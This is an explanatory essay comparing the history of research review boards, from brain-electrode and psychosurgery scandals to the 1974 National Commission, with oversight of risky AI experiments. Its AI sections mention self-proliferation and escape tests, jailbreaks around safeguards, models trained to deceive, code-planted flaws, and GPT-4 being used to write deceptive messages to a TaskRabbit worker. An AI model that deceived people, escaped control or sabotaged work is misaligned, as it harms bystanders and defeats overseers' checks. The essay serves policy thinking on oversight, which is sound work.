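# What the history of research review boards suggests for overseeing risky AI experiments

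## What is a research review board, and what is a risky AI experiment?

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. Most boards belong to the university or hospital that does the research, although some are businesses that review studies for a fee. The United States began requiring them by law in 1974, after scandals over brain stimulation, psychosurgery and other experiments on people. Many other countries have equivalents, often called research ethics committees.

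Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) also run experiments, and some could hurt people. A company may test whether its newest model can help a novice make a biological weapon, or give a model access to a computer network to see what it does. Training a large model is itself something of an experiment, because nobody can fully predict what the model will be able to do. IRBs review very little of this work because of the rules they follow.

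### How a board reaches a decision

American boards work mainly under the Common Rule, a regulation that federal agencies adopted together in 1991 and revised in 2017. The revised version was still in force in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). It may change again soon. In September, Gill's *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026) reported that the Department of Health and Human Services was drafting a proposal to loosen it.

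The rule applies to research on human subjects that a federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples by intervening or interacting with that person, or whose identifiable private information the investigator uses, even if the two never meet.

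In a hypothetical case, a neurosurgeon at a university hospital wants to test whether a new electrode, implanted deep in the brain, relieves severe depression in patients whom drugs have not helped. Twelve adults will have the operation, and she will follow them for two years. The National Institutes of Health, a federal agency, is funding the study, so the Common Rule applies.

She begins by writing a protocol, the plan of the experiment. Because the electrode is a medical device, she writes for both the hospital's IRB and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Stanford University's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2015) reproduces the federal definition of a "significant risk" device, which includes implants that present a potential for serious risk to the subject. Many experimental devices for the brain and nerves fall into this class, according to the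 FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*. A study of a significant risk device cannot begin until both the FDA and an IRB have approved it.

In its guide *IDE Application*, the FDA asks applicants for a report of all earlier laboratory, animal and human testing, including unpublished results that count against the device. It also asks for the protocol, an analysis of the added risks and how the investigators will reduce them, written procedures for monitoring the trial, and the consent forms. The common faults it lists include leaving out adverse information, giving no reason for the choice of animal and failing to identify all the risks. The agency's rules on human subjects differ in places from the Common Rule, and a study like this one has to satisfy both. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA proposed a rule in 2022 to bring the two closer but never finalised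 it.

At the hospital, someone has to decide how much review the protocol needs. Some research, such as anonymous surveys, ordinary classroom studies and taste tests of wholesome food, is exempt from most of the Common Rule. Exempt research also includes "benign behavioral interventions", in which consenting adults do something brief, harmless and painless, such as solving puzzles while the researchers vary the noise. Other research qualifies for expedited review if it appears on a published list and carries no more than minimal risk, meaning no more than a person meets in daily life or in a routine examination. The chair, or an experienced member whom the chair picks, can approve an expedited study alone, but only the full board can reject one. The electrode trial goes to the full board because brain surgery carries more than minimal risk.

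A board must have at least five members, of varied backgrounds. They must include someone whose main concerns are scientific, someone whose main concerns are not, and someone with no tie to the institution, either personally or through close family. One person can fill two of these places. A retired schoolteacher from the town, for example, would count as both the non-scientist and the outsider. A member with a conflicting interest, such as the surgeon's business partner, may answer questions but takes no other part in the review. If nobody on the board understands electrodes, the board can invite a specialist, who advises but does not vote.

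More than half the members must attend the meeting, including at least one non-scientist, and a majority of those present decides. On the smallest legal board, three people can hold a valid meeting and two of them can approve a study that involves brain surgery. The member from outside the institution does not have to attend.

To approve the trial, the members must find that it meets every criterion in the rule. The surgeon must have reduced the risks to subjects through sound design and, where possible, by using procedures the patients are already having. For example, the board might ask whether she can plan the operation from brain scans that the patients' doctors have already ordered. The remaining risks, such as bleeding, infection and mood swings, must be reasonable in relation to the possible benefit to the patients and the importance of the knowledge the trial may produce. The board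 has no formula for weighing these. Some patients would accept a small chance of a stroke for a fair chance of relief from an illness that no other treatment has helped, and the board must judge whether that trade-off is reasonable to offer them.

The choice of subjects must be fair, and boards must take particular care over people who are open to coercion or undue influence, such as prisoners and adults whose illness impairs their judgement. A surgeon who planned to recruit only from a locked ward because those patients are easy to reach would have trouble getting approval.

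The board next considers informed consent. The consent form must open with a short account of why someone might or might not want to take part. It must then cover the purpose, procedures, foreseeable risks and alternatives, and make clear that the patient can refuse without penalty or loss of benefits. It may not ask anyone to give up legal rights. Withdrawing from the electrode trial may require a second operation, so the form should explain what withdrawal would involve. If a patient is too ill to decide, a legally authorised representative can consent instead.

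Where appropriate, the plan must also protect the subjects' privacy and provide for monitoring the data as they come in. In some trials, an independent data monitoring board reviews the data and can advise stopping the trial early.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, boards should not weigh the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". For example, a board should not refuse the surgeon because a member fears that a successful trial would tempt governments to put electrodes into offenders, even if she is right.

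The board can approve the protocol, refuse it or require changes. Suppose it requires a psychiatrist from outside the trial to check that each patient understands the form, and requires the hospital to pay for removing the electrode from anyone who asks. The surgeon agrees, and the board approves. If it had refused, it would have had to give her written reasons and a chance to reply. The hospital's managers could still cancel the approved trial, but they could not overrule a refusal. If a second American hospital joined, both would normally have to rely on a single board.

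The board keeps overseeing the trial after the first operation. It conducts a continuing review of a trial of this kind at least once a year, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. Between reviews, the surgeon must promptly report unanticipated problems, and she must get the board's approval before changing anything, unless the change removes an immediate hazard to a patient. The board can send someone to watch the consent conversations. If the fourth patient has an unexpected severe seizure, the board can suspend or end the trial, and must then give its reasons to the surgeon, the hospital and the funding agency.

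### The AI experiments in question

The AI models discussed here get their abilities from training on large amounts of data, and their developers often learn what a model can do only by trying it. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general ability at the time.

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, makes the case for such tests. It lists nine dangerous capabilities, including breaking into computers, deceiving people and helping to build weapons. Another is "self-proliferation", which covers escaping from the system the model runs on, earning money, and using it to buy computing power and run other AI systems. The paper focuses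 on harms on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It treats a model's inclination to do harm as a matter for separate tests, because a model without that inclination can still be dangerous when used by someone who wants to do harm.

Many leading companies have since committed to this kind of testing, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting the results. Much of the testing consists of benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring scheme. Running a benchmark poses almost no danger. The question set is more of a worry because, as Shevlane and colleagues pointed out, someone else could use it to train a model in the skill it measures.

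Other tests are riskier to run. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and may add filters that block certain answers. If testers leave these safeguards on, a low score may mean only that the safeguards worked. Users sometimes find ways around them ("jailbreaks"), and a model that looked harmless then turns out to have extensive dangerous knowledge. McCaslin and colleagues therefore want every report to state which safeguards were active during the test. To measure a model's abilities more accurately, testers may use a version without safeguards, or give the model extra training to bring out a hidden ability. The resulting model can be more dangerous than anything the company sells. Anyone who stole it would have no safeguards to get around, and the methods that brought out the ability might work on similar models elsewhere.

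Testing agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a web browser, raises a different problem because the most realistic test is to let them act in the real world. Before the release of GPT-4 in 2023, evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for odd jobs. Shevlane and colleagues cited this as an example of how testing exposes outsiders to a model. They warned that, in the extreme case, a badly managed test for self-proliferation, the ability of a model to spread copies of itself, could let the model spread.

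A human uplift study measures how much a model helps people do something, compared with ordinary tools such as internet search. Researchers often run it as a randomised trial in which one group gets the model and another gets only the internet. The difference between their results is the uplift. McCaslin and colleagues note that Anthropic ran a controlled trial like this on acquiring and planning biological weapons for its report on the Claude 4 models. The participants are in little danger. The larger concern is what they learn and how useful their written answers might be to somebody else.

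Some safety researchers go further and train a model to misbehave, for example to deceive its users, so that they can study the fault and test whether their methods would detect or fix it. Theory about deceptive models is a poor substitute for examining one. Shevlane and colleagues discussed the closely related practice of deliberately training models to have dangerous capabilities. They distinguished the routine use of known methods from work that finds a new way to produce a dangerous capability. They thought the second kind was arguably comparable to gain-of-function research, in which virologists give a pathogen new or stronger properties, and that it may need very high security and a demanding risk assessment. The risk also depends heavily on what else the model can do. A small model that lies poses little danger, but a frontier model that lies and can also break into computers has a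 dangerous ability and gives its makers a reason to distrust it.

Finally, there is the training run, the computation that produces a model or substantially extends its abilities. A developer running one may be creating a hazard, whereas an evaluator is usually examining a model that already exists. Shevlane and colleagues recommended testing smaller models first, using the results to forecast what the planned run would produce, and then testing the new model at regular intervals during the run. Worrying results should be enough to delay or pause the run. The forecast is the weak point because some abilities appear only at larger scale, and tests on smaller models may not reveal them. The model could also cause harm before its public launch. Someone could steal it, or the company's own engineers could start using it to write code before anyone has checked whether it plants subtle flaws. Shevlane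 and colleagues suggested that in a mature system of oversight, a potentially risky run could require approval from an outside auditor or a regulator, which is close to what an IRB does for the electrode trial.

### Why an algorithm is not a human subject

Most AI research nevertheless falls outside IRB review. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explained in *ESR* how this happens at Stanford University, where they worked. The Common Rule protects a person *about whom* an investigator obtains information. If the research is about an algorithm, boards like Stanford's conclude that there is no human subject and that the project is outside their jurisdiction, however many people the algorithm might eventually affect.

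In the TaskRabbit episode, a real person received deceptive messages, but a board that reasoned as Stanford's did would probably have found no human subject, because the evaluators wanted to learn about GPT-4. One could argue that the worker was a human subject, since the test involved interacting with the worker and depended on the worker's responses.

Uplift studies have human subjects, so a university that ran one with federal money would have to apply the Common Rule. This may not help much. In a short uplift study, consenting adults sit at a desk and write answers. If the researchers kept the records anonymous, the study could count as a benign behavioural intervention, which is the same exempt class as solving puzzles under noisy conditions. A longer study, or one with laboratory work, would get a proper review, but the board would ask whether the risks to the participants were reasonable,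 and they probably would be.

The bar on long-range effects widens the gap, because it would keep a board from weighing the chance that a stranger uses a published result to build a weapon. The bar does not strictly cover an accident during the experiment, such as a model copying itself out of a test environment, because nobody has applied any knowledge. But the approval criteria in the Code of Federal Regulations concern risks to subjects, and people outside the experiment are not its subjects. The duty to report unanticipated problems "involving risks to subjects or others" does cover outsiders, but it applies only after a problem has occurred.

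Company experiments can fall outside the Common Rule for two more reasons. The rule applies to research that is federally funded or regulated, so a firm that pays for its own AI experiments and is not testing a drug or medical device will generally not be covered. A training run intended to create a product also may not count as research under the rule, because its designers are not trying to add to generalizable knowledge.

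An AI project can still fall under the rule if it uses personal data, because using someone's identifiable private information makes that person a research subject. But the rule doesn't cover information without identifiers, and it exempts research on publicly available information. The Congressional Research Service treats it as an open question whether current protections are enough when researchers use private information to develop AI, and notes concerns that AI is making it easier to identify people from "anonymous" data. Solving these privacy problems would not stop a model from helping someone make a weapon.

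Bernstein and colleagues distinguished risks to human subjects from risks to human society. Their remedy was a separate panel, the Ethics and Society Review board, which looked at the possible harms to society from projects that a large AI institute at Stanford wanted to fund. The institute agreed to withhold money until researchers had completed the review, so the panel needed no change in the law. The institute kept the final decision on funding. The panel handled 41 proposals in its first year.

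### Who bears the risk, and who can agree to it

The electrode trial puts nearly all of its risk on twelve people whom the surgeon can identify. She can tell each of them what may go wrong, and any of them can refuse. A laboratory worker who handles a dangerous virus can also be told about her own risk of infection and refuse it, though it is harder to quit a job than to leave a trial. But the virus could also spread to her neighbours, who have not agreed to that risk. Biology has separate institutional biosafety committees to review such work.

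Bystanders to an AI test could sometimes give consent, if the testers knew in advance who they would be. For example, the owner of a server can agree to let an agent attack it. People can sometimes consent even to being deceived. The Common Rule allows some harmless studies in which people agree beforehand that the researchers may mislead them. An evaluator who hires strangers online could ask for the same agreement, though this would make the test somewhat less realistic. But testers can't ask the owners of every system that an agent might reach by mistake.

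Individual consent is not possible when an experiment puts the whole public at risk. Millions of people would not all give the same answer, and those who refused could still be affected by a stolen model or an escaped virus. A legally authorised representative can decide for a patient who is too ill to do so. The public's closest equivalent is a government, which can permit or forbid an experiment on people's behalf even if none of them has agreed to it.

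| Experiment | Who bears the main risk | Who can consent |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of a brain electrode | The subject | The subject, or a legally authorised representative |
| Laboratory work on a dangerous virus | The laboratory worker; the public, if the virus escapes | The worker, for the worker's own risk only |
| Human uplift study | The public, if someone misuses what the study teaches; the subjects, slightly | The subjects, for their own risk only |
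| Test of a model without safeguards | The public, if the model or the testers' methods leak | No individual |
| Test of an agent on a real network | Bystanders whom it contacts or whose systems it enters; the public, if it spreads | Bystanders, if the testers can identify them and ask first |
| Model trained to misbehave | The public, if the model is capable and gets out | No individual |
| Large training run | The public | No individual |

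## What were the brain stimulation experiments, and why did they become a scandal?

Psychosurgery is brain surgery meant to change a person's behaviour or emotions. The best-known kind is the lobotomy, in which a surgeon cuts into or destroys part of the frontal lobes. The Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz and a surgical colleague began operating on psychiatric patients in 1935, after Moniz heard that removing frontal tissue had calmed monkeys and chimpanzees. He won a Nobel Prize for this work in 1949 (Chandler, Cabrera and colleagues, *International Legal Approaches to Neurosurgery for Psychiatric Disorders*, 2021). American surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, most of them in the decade after 1945. That figure comes from the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977), which contains the report of a commission that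 Congress created in 1974. Lobotomies became much rarer in the late 1950s, as reports of side effects accumulated and drugs for mental illness became available.

By then some researchers were using a finer instrument, a thin wire called an electrode. A surgeon can drill a small hole in the skull and lower the electrode deep into the brain, where it can record electrical activity or stimulate the tissue around its tip. A strong enough current can also destroy that tissue. Destruction is permanent, while stimulation ends when the current stops, but the two were often conflated in the later argument.

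### Robert Heath's patients

Robert Heath founded the department of psychiatry and neurology at Tulane University in New Orleans in 1949 and ran it until 1980. He began implanting electrodes in 1950, mostly in patients from the back wards of state mental hospitals. According to Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality*, he left the wires in place for a few days at first and later for years. He was most interested in the septal region, a deep brain area that researchers had linked with pleasure, and he hoped that stimulating it would relieve schizophrenia. By 1955 he had concluded that the lasting benefits to these patients "have not been significant" (Perez, 2023, *Bill Rushton*), but he kept the method and looked for other uses for it.

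Some of the work is hard to describe as treatment. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* describes a 1963 paper in which Heath's group reported an experiment on a 35-year-old man with electrodes in eight brain structures. The researchers had labelled the electrodes "rewarding" or "aversive". They gave the man a lever and a button that each activated one electrode, then changed the connections and the current. They were repeating on a person what others had done with rats, cats, monkeys and dolphins. Stimulation had made those animals' behaviour predictable.

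Heath's most notorious subject was a 24-year-old man known as B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) reports that he had temporal lobe epilepsy and had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. He was also gay, which American psychiatry then classed as a disorder, and the two researchers tried to make him heterosexual. They gave him a device that let him stimulate his own septal region, and he used it 1,500 times in one session. He protested whenever they took it away. Later they showed him a heterosexual pornographic film. Finally, Heath paid a woman $50 to have sex with B-19 in a curtained room while instruments next door recorded his brain waves.

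Heath reported that B-19 later had a ten-month relationship with a married woman and had sex with men only twice more, for money. But John Goethe, a former colleague of Heath's who knew B-19, told Colvile (2016), in *The man who fried gay people’s brains*, that he was "sort of asexual" and unhappy about many other things.

Accounts also differ on how freely B-19 agreed. According to Scientific American, he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he consented. Bill Rushton, the journalist who exposed the experiment in a New Orleans newspaper in 1974, reported that B-19 had accepted psychiatric observation at a public hospital so that the authorities would drop drug charges, and that he then went to Heath's laboratory despite his own objections and his therapist's. Goethe said that B-19 had approached Heath for help. These accounts may be partly compatible, since a man whom psychiatry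 called sick might well have asked for a cure. But if Rushton was right about the charges, B-19 would have asked under threat of prosecution. Heath's papers might settle the question, but Tulane refused Colvile access to them, and a librarian there has since said that neither its medical library nor its archives hold them.

The most damaging criticism at the time came from Elliot Valenstein, a neuroscientist who had done brain stimulation research himself. In his 1973 book *Brain Control*, he argued that much of Heath's work was invalid because it lacked controls (comparisons that would rule out other explanations) and because Heath read what he wanted into the data. Some people told Valenstein that patients pressed the button because they thought Heath wanted them to. B-19's protests suggest that the effect was real for him, but they are weak evidence that the stimulation changed anyone's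 illness or sexuality.

Heath's supposed discovery of taraxein shows the same weakness. In 1956 he announced that he had found this substance in people with schizophrenia and that it could produce symptoms of the disease in anyone who received it, but nobody else could find it. James Eaton, another colleague, told Colvile that subjects acted strangely when Heath gave them the injection but not when other doctors did.

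Valenstein complained that a behavioural therapy seemed to get similar results to the B-19 experiment with much less effort. He did not object to the experiment's aim. A committee of Heath's scientific peers might therefore have demanded better controls and still approved an attempt to change a man's sexuality with electrodes in his brain.

Heath's former colleagues mostly remember him as devoted to patients whom the rest of medicine had neglected. But Alan Baumeister, the leading academic expert on the programme, told Colvile that the experiments were "dubious and precarious" even for their own time, and that some could not conceivably have been for the patient's benefit. Few people said so while the experiments were going on. In *The Tulane electrical brain stimulation program*, Baumeister (2000) found that for nearly twenty years almost all professional and popular accounts praised the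 programme.

A rule covering only federally funded research would have missed much of this. According to Colvile, the first director of the National Institute of Mental Health disliked Heath's work and made sure he never got federal money for it, so Heath raised money from private donors. And when he could not get permission in New Orleans to sever the connections between the two halves of a young woman's brain, he found a hospital in California that allowed it. A psychiatrist who had treated her said she had been suicidal and homicidal before the operation and "a dream" after it.

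### Delgado and the bull

José Delgado, a Spanish physiologist at Yale University, worked mainly with animals but also implanted electrodes in about 25 patients. He built the "stimoceiver", a small radio device that carried signals to and from the brain while the subject moved freely. In one experiment, he stimulated the dominant monkey in a colony for five seconds every minute for an hour. The monkey looked more peaceful, and the others wandered around the cage without their usual respect for him. Delgado also entered a bullring in Spain and stopped a charging bull by radio, which put him on the front page of the *New York Times*.

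The current had gone to the bull's caudate nucleus, a part of the brain involved in movement. *Neurorights in History* (Schleim, 2021), a review of Delgado's and Valenstein's books, reports Valenstein's explanation that the current had probably interrupted the bull's movement in general. If so, the bull may have stopped charging without becoming less aggressive.

One of Delgado's patients was J. P., a 20-year-old woman with epilepsy who had attacked two people with a knife or scissors and was confined to a ward for the criminally insane. She was playing the guitar and singing when he stimulated her right amygdala, a region involved in fear and aggression. After seven seconds she threw the guitar and attacked the wall, and she took several minutes to calm down. The same thing happened when he repeated the stimulation on another day. The experiment had a medical purpose, since Delgado was looking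 for the source of her rages, but it also meant deliberately provoking rage in a confined patient.

In 1969 Delgado published *Physical Control of the Mind: Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, which argued that people had learned to control atoms but not themselves, and that the government should make "conquering of the human mind" a national goal like landing on the moon. He also wrote that electrical stimulation of the right strength "always prevailed over free will", but his example was only a patient who could not stop a hand from bending. The book's five-point plan asked for more research, cooperation between disciplines, more scientists in the field, and better teaching about the mind for children and for the public. None of the points called for putting electrodes into ordinary citizens, although Schleim reads the larger vision as one in which stimulation would control violent people.

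Valenstein thought that brain stimulation would not have predictable effects. Surgeons could not place electrodes very precisely, and brains differ. A person's response to the same current also depends on their personality, the situation and what they have learned. He also doubted that anyone could remove aggression without damaging abilities that people want to keep.

Historians working from archives have since defended Delgado on other grounds. They argue that people have wrongly equated him with Walter Freeman, the neurologist who brought the lobotomy to the United States, although the two differed widely in their methods, aims and ethics. Freeman performed or supervised operations on more than 3,500 people that permanently destroyed brain tissue, whereas a doctor can switch off or remove an electrode. But this defence does not answer Valenstein, who was asking what the experiments had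 proved. Delgado also used his device on a patient of two Boston doctors who destroyed brain tissue to treat violence, so it did play a part in psychosurgery.

### Surgery as a remedy for riots

The doctors were the neurosurgeon Vernon Mark and the psychiatrist Frank Ervin. In September 1967, after a summer of riots in American cities, they and another neurosurgeon, William Sweet, wrote to the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They asked why, if slum conditions alone caused riots, most people in slums did not riot. They suggested that the violent few had something wrong with their brains, and called for research to "pinpoint, diagnose, and treat those people with low violence thresholds". *Psychosurgery for Political Purposes*, a hostile article by the psychiatrist Breggin (1975), quotes the letter at length.

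In an article the next year, Mark and Ervin gave poverty a major role in "social protest and urban riots", and gave brain dysfunction an equally important one. They even wondered about the brains of police officers who had hurt people during the riots. Still, a reader could reasonably be frightened by doctors who grouped protest with riots and then proposed to look for a cause in the protesters' brains.

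They had little experience to support such a large claim. According to Breggin, they had operated on two patients when *Life* magazine presented their work in June 1968 as a possible remedy for national violence. Their book *Violence and the Brain* (1970) described four. One was Thomas R., an engineer who chased and sometimes assaulted drivers who cut him off. The medical journal's news pages had reported no further incidents in the seven months after his treatment. Breggin countered that, according to hospital records, the last operation was only four months before the report. By then, he wrote, Thomas was psychotic and partly blind, had lost some of his memory, and was terrified of another operation.

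Breggin was leading a campaign against these men, so we should not rely on his account alone. But he could also cite Ernst Rodin, a neurologist at the Lafayette Clinic in Detroit, which was planning a similar operation and had reason to hope the Boston results were good. Rodin visited the project and found nothing to support the claims about any of the four patients. He reported that all four had needed custodial care after surgery. He described the Boston work in a memorandum to the clinic's director in August 1972.

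By that time Mark and Ervin had public money. In 1970 Congress directed the National Institute of Mental Health to award them a $500,000 contract, and the Justice Department later added several hundred thousand dollars, partly for ways to screen people for violence. Most scientists compete for federal grants, and other scientists judge their proposals. By Breggin's account, the Boston group avoided this process by going straight to Congress.

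### The campaign against psychosurgery

In February 1972, a sympathetic member of Congress placed Breggin's article attacking the "return of lobotomy" in the *Congressional Record*. Another article followed in March. Many Americans were ready to believe him. The film *A Clockwork Orange* had just shown a government conditioning a violent criminal, and Michael Crichton's novel *The Terminal Man* was about a patient with electrodes in his brain. News then broke that three prisoners at Vacaville in California had undergone psychosurgery in 1972, and that the Justice Department was supporting research that might lead to more operations. *Ebony*, a magazine with a large black readership, covered the story in February 1973.

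That month a Senate health subcommittee under Edward Kennedy held hearings. Breggin described psychosurgery as mutilation, while the surgeon Orlando Andy defended it as accepted therapy for certain disorders. Heath was more cautious than his record would suggest. He agreed with the National Institute of Mental Health that psychosurgery was experimental and should be done only as research, with the reviews and protections that research required.

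Willard Gaylin, who led the Hastings Institute, a medical ethics research centre, argued that a dictator would hardly plant electrodes in 200 million people when he could control them with television, schools and drugs. Frank Ervin later made much the same point, adding that surgery is difficult to do in secret. They were surely right about whole populations. But staff in a prison or locked ward need to control only the people already held there, and the Vacaville operations had shown that surgeons would operate on prisoners.

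Meanwhile, Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights wrote to the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare and to the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration, the part of the Justice Department that funded research on crime, to ask what they had paid for. In February 1974, five months before the new federal law on research passed, the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration stopped funding research that involved psychosurgery. The subcommittee published its report on behaviour modification in November 1974, reprinting the judgment in a Michigan lawsuit and chapters of *Violence and the Brain*.

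### Kaimowitz and the limits of consent

The lawsuit, Kaimowitz v. Department of Mental Health, concerned the operation the Lafayette Clinic was planning. The Michigan legislature had funded a study comparing psychosurgery with hormone treatment as ways to reduce aggression. The first subject was to be a man the state had confined as a "criminal sexual psychopath". Surgeons planned to destroy part of his amygdala, a procedure called an amygdalotomy. He and his parents had signed a consent form.

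Two committees at the clinic, one scientific and one for human rights, had already approved the operation. It was called off only because Gabe Kaimowitz, a legal aid lawyer from outside the clinic, intervened in January 1973. The clinic's director had received Rodin's memorandum five months earlier.

In July, three judges of a Michigan trial court ruled that the man could not validly consent. Valid consent had to be competent, voluntary and informed, and the judges thought that life in an institution undermined the first two. A patient who depends on the staff for everything, including his release, is badly placed to refuse them. His consent could not be informed either, because there was no scientific basis for predicting what the operation would do. Experts had testified that it would probably flatten his emotions and impair his memory and abstract reasoning. His parents could not consent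 for him, because a guardian could not agree to psychosurgery if the patient himself was unable to.

The judges also argued from the Constitution that freedom of speech must include the freedom to generate ideas, and that the right to privacy must cover the mind. They concluded that the state could not accept a patient's consent to surgery that would interfere with his thinking. Legal commentators found this odd, since a competent person's freedom of thought might also include the freedom to choose an operation. Others objected to presuming that every confined patient is incompetent without examining each one.

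The judges said that a confined patient could still consent to accepted neurological treatment, and even to an amygdalotomy if it ever became accepted. Consent to this operation was impossible partly because the evidence for it was so poor that nobody could tell the patient what he was agreeing to. It is less clear why two committees, both part of the clinic that wanted to operate, had failed to see this. They may have weighed the risks differently or relied too much on the signed forms.

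Oregon and California set up a different kind of committee. Oregon's law, passed in 1973 shortly before the Michigan ruling, required each operation to be approved by a nine-member board appointed by the governor. For patients outside the criminal justice system, California later gave the decision to three doctors, only one of whom the hospital could choose. Its law also required at least 72 hours between written consent and surgery.

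### The commission's surprising report

In September 1973, Senator Beall proposed a two-year ban on psychosurgery in facilities that received federal money. The Senate dropped the ban because it knew too little about the subject. Instead, the National Research Act of 1974, which was also a response to the Tuskegee syphilis study, required a new National Commission to find out how surgeons had used psychosurgery and when, if ever, they should use it.

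The Commission counted electrode implants and direct brain stimulation as psychosurgery when their main purpose was to change behaviour or emotion. It hired Valenstein, already a well-known critic, to review the published evidence. He found 152 articles that reported results, and 54 percent of them contained no data from objective tests. He also rated the articles' scientific quality from 1 to 6, where 6 meant a plain description with no comparison group, and 41 percent of the American articles got a 6. Surveys of neurosurgeons suggested that about 400 psychosurgical operations were performed in the United States each year, nearly half of them by four surgeons.

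The Commission then paid two independent teams to examine patients. One, from Boston University, compared 27 people who had already had surgery with eight similar patients who had not. Fourteen of the 27 had done very well, and another seven had improved moderately. The other team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied 34 patients who underwent a cingulotomy, which destroys a small area in the middle of the brain. Of the 18 patients the team saw before and after surgery, nine of the 11 with persistent pain had complete or nearly complete relief, and five of the seven with depression had at least some. Results for the other 16 were mixed. Three patients across the two studies had seizures for the first time after surgery, but the teams found few other losses they could attribute to it.

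The Commission concluded that more than half of these 61 patients had improved significantly and that there was "at least tentative evidence" that some psychosurgery worked. It declined to recommend a ban.

This astonished the health lawyer George Annas, who had expected a body set up to protect subjects to be harder on the surgeons. In *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, Annas calculated that the success rate fell to about 43 percent without the pain patients, whose surgery was less controversial. It fell below 30 percent, less than some surgeons had achieved with a placebo, if he counted a first operation as a failure whenever the patient had needed another. That seems harsh, since a patient who recovers after a second operation has still recovered, though at twice the risk. His more serious objection is that the four surgeons had volunteered their cases, and surgeons who fear lawsuits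 are unlikely to volunteer their worst. The Commission also had not studied anyone like the Michigan patient, who was involuntarily confined and faced an amygdalotomy for violence. Its findings made cingulotomy for pain or depression look more reasonable, but they did not support Mark and Ervin's programme.

Critics went too far when they charged that surgeons were using psychosurgery against black people, women and political dissidents. Among 600 patients of some of the most active surgeons, one was black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. These figures came from the surgeons themselves and may be unreliable, but nobody produced better ones. Women made up 56 percent of patients, roughly in line with their share of the relevant diagnoses. The Commission found no evidence of surgery for political control, and the only prisoners it could identify who had undergone psychosurgery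 were the three at Vacaville. Jesse Barber, a black neurosurgeon at Howard University, worried that the outcry was keeping black patients from a treatment that might help them.

But the critics were right that there was a federally funded plan to look for brain disease among rioters. They were also right that surgeons were doing irreversible operations on weak evidence, and that some of the people who consented were poorly placed to refuse.

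The Commission proposed to control psychosurgery with review boards. Until an operation had proved safe and effective, a surgeon could perform it only at an institution with an IRB that the government had approved to review such operations. The board would check the surgeon's competence, the choice of patient, the plans for testing the patient before and after surgery, and the patient's consent. For people living in mental institutions, a national board would first have to find that the operation had a demonstrable benefit. Prisoners, children, involuntary patients and adults who could not consent would also need a court's approval. No surgeon could operate on an adult who objected. The Commission also wanted national records of every operation and the power to withhold federal funds from institutions that broke the rules.

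Annas feared that the boards would become a rubber stamp, and wanted every patient to appear before a board in person. Patricia King, a law professor on the Commission, dissented from part of the plan. She thought it "outrageous" to ask an IRB to decide whether someone living in an institution could consent, and wanted a court to review those cases even when the patient had entered voluntarily. She suggested that some people might "agree" to commit themselves in exchange for reduced or dropped charges, a possibility that closely resembles what Rushton had reported about B-19.

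The government adopted less of this than the Commission had hoped. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare declined to seek a law in its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978), published about a year after the legal deadline. Nearly all psychosurgery took place in private medical practice, which the department had no clear authority to regulate. The department was also more confident about the evidence than the Commission had been, stating that the surgery had positive results and rarely had bad side effects. It offered to help professional associations set up a committee to write voluntary guidelines and organise local review panels, and expected peer pressure and fear of malpractice suits to make surgeons comply.

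The department promised binding rules, stricter than the Commission's, for operations it supported. They would ban psychosurgery on prisoners, children, involuntary patients and anyone else who could not give informed consent. The Public Health Service was not performing or supporting any psychosurgery at the time.

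## How did scandals over human experiments become standing boards?

The review boards that the Commission wanted to put in charge of psychosurgery already existed. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had used a committee to review experiments at its own hospital since 1953. In 1966 its parent agency, the Public Health Service, began requiring similar committees at the institutions it funded. Congress wrote this requirement into law in 1974, after the press exposed the Tuskegee syphilis study.

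Training courses for researchers often trace the boards to the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 when they convicted Nazi doctors of crimes in human experiments. The sociologist Laura Stark, in *Behind Closed Doors*, instead traced them to the committee at the NIH hospital. In The Wesleyan Connection's *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (2012), she recalled taking one of these courses while reading historians' explanations of why the code had so little effect on American medicine.

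### Healthy volunteers at the NIH hospital

The hospital, the Clinical Center, opened in 1953 to do research on patients. It also needed healthy people for comparison, and most of these volunteers belonged to religious groups that regarded taking part as a form of service. A doctor can justify some risk to a sick patient by the hope of curing him, but that justification doesn't apply to a healthy volunteer. Officials were unsure how much danger they could ask a healthy volunteer to accept or how much they had to tell him, according to *The Public Health Service Guidelines Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972), which draws on agency files and interviews with officials.

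In November 1953 the NIH adopted rules for what it called "group consideration". Every project on healthy volunteers went to a Clinical Research Committee. A project on patients went there only if someone in charge referred it as unusually hazardous or as a departure from accepted medical practice. The committee gave advice, and the NIH director made the decision. Researchers had to explain the experiment in terms the subject could understand, but they needed written consent only when the hazard was unusual.

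James Shannon, who ran the NIH from 1955 to 1968, told Frankel that officials had thought an administrative body would be intruding if it came between doctor and patient. As a result, sick people got less protection than healthy ones, even though the sick depended on the doctors who were experimenting on them.

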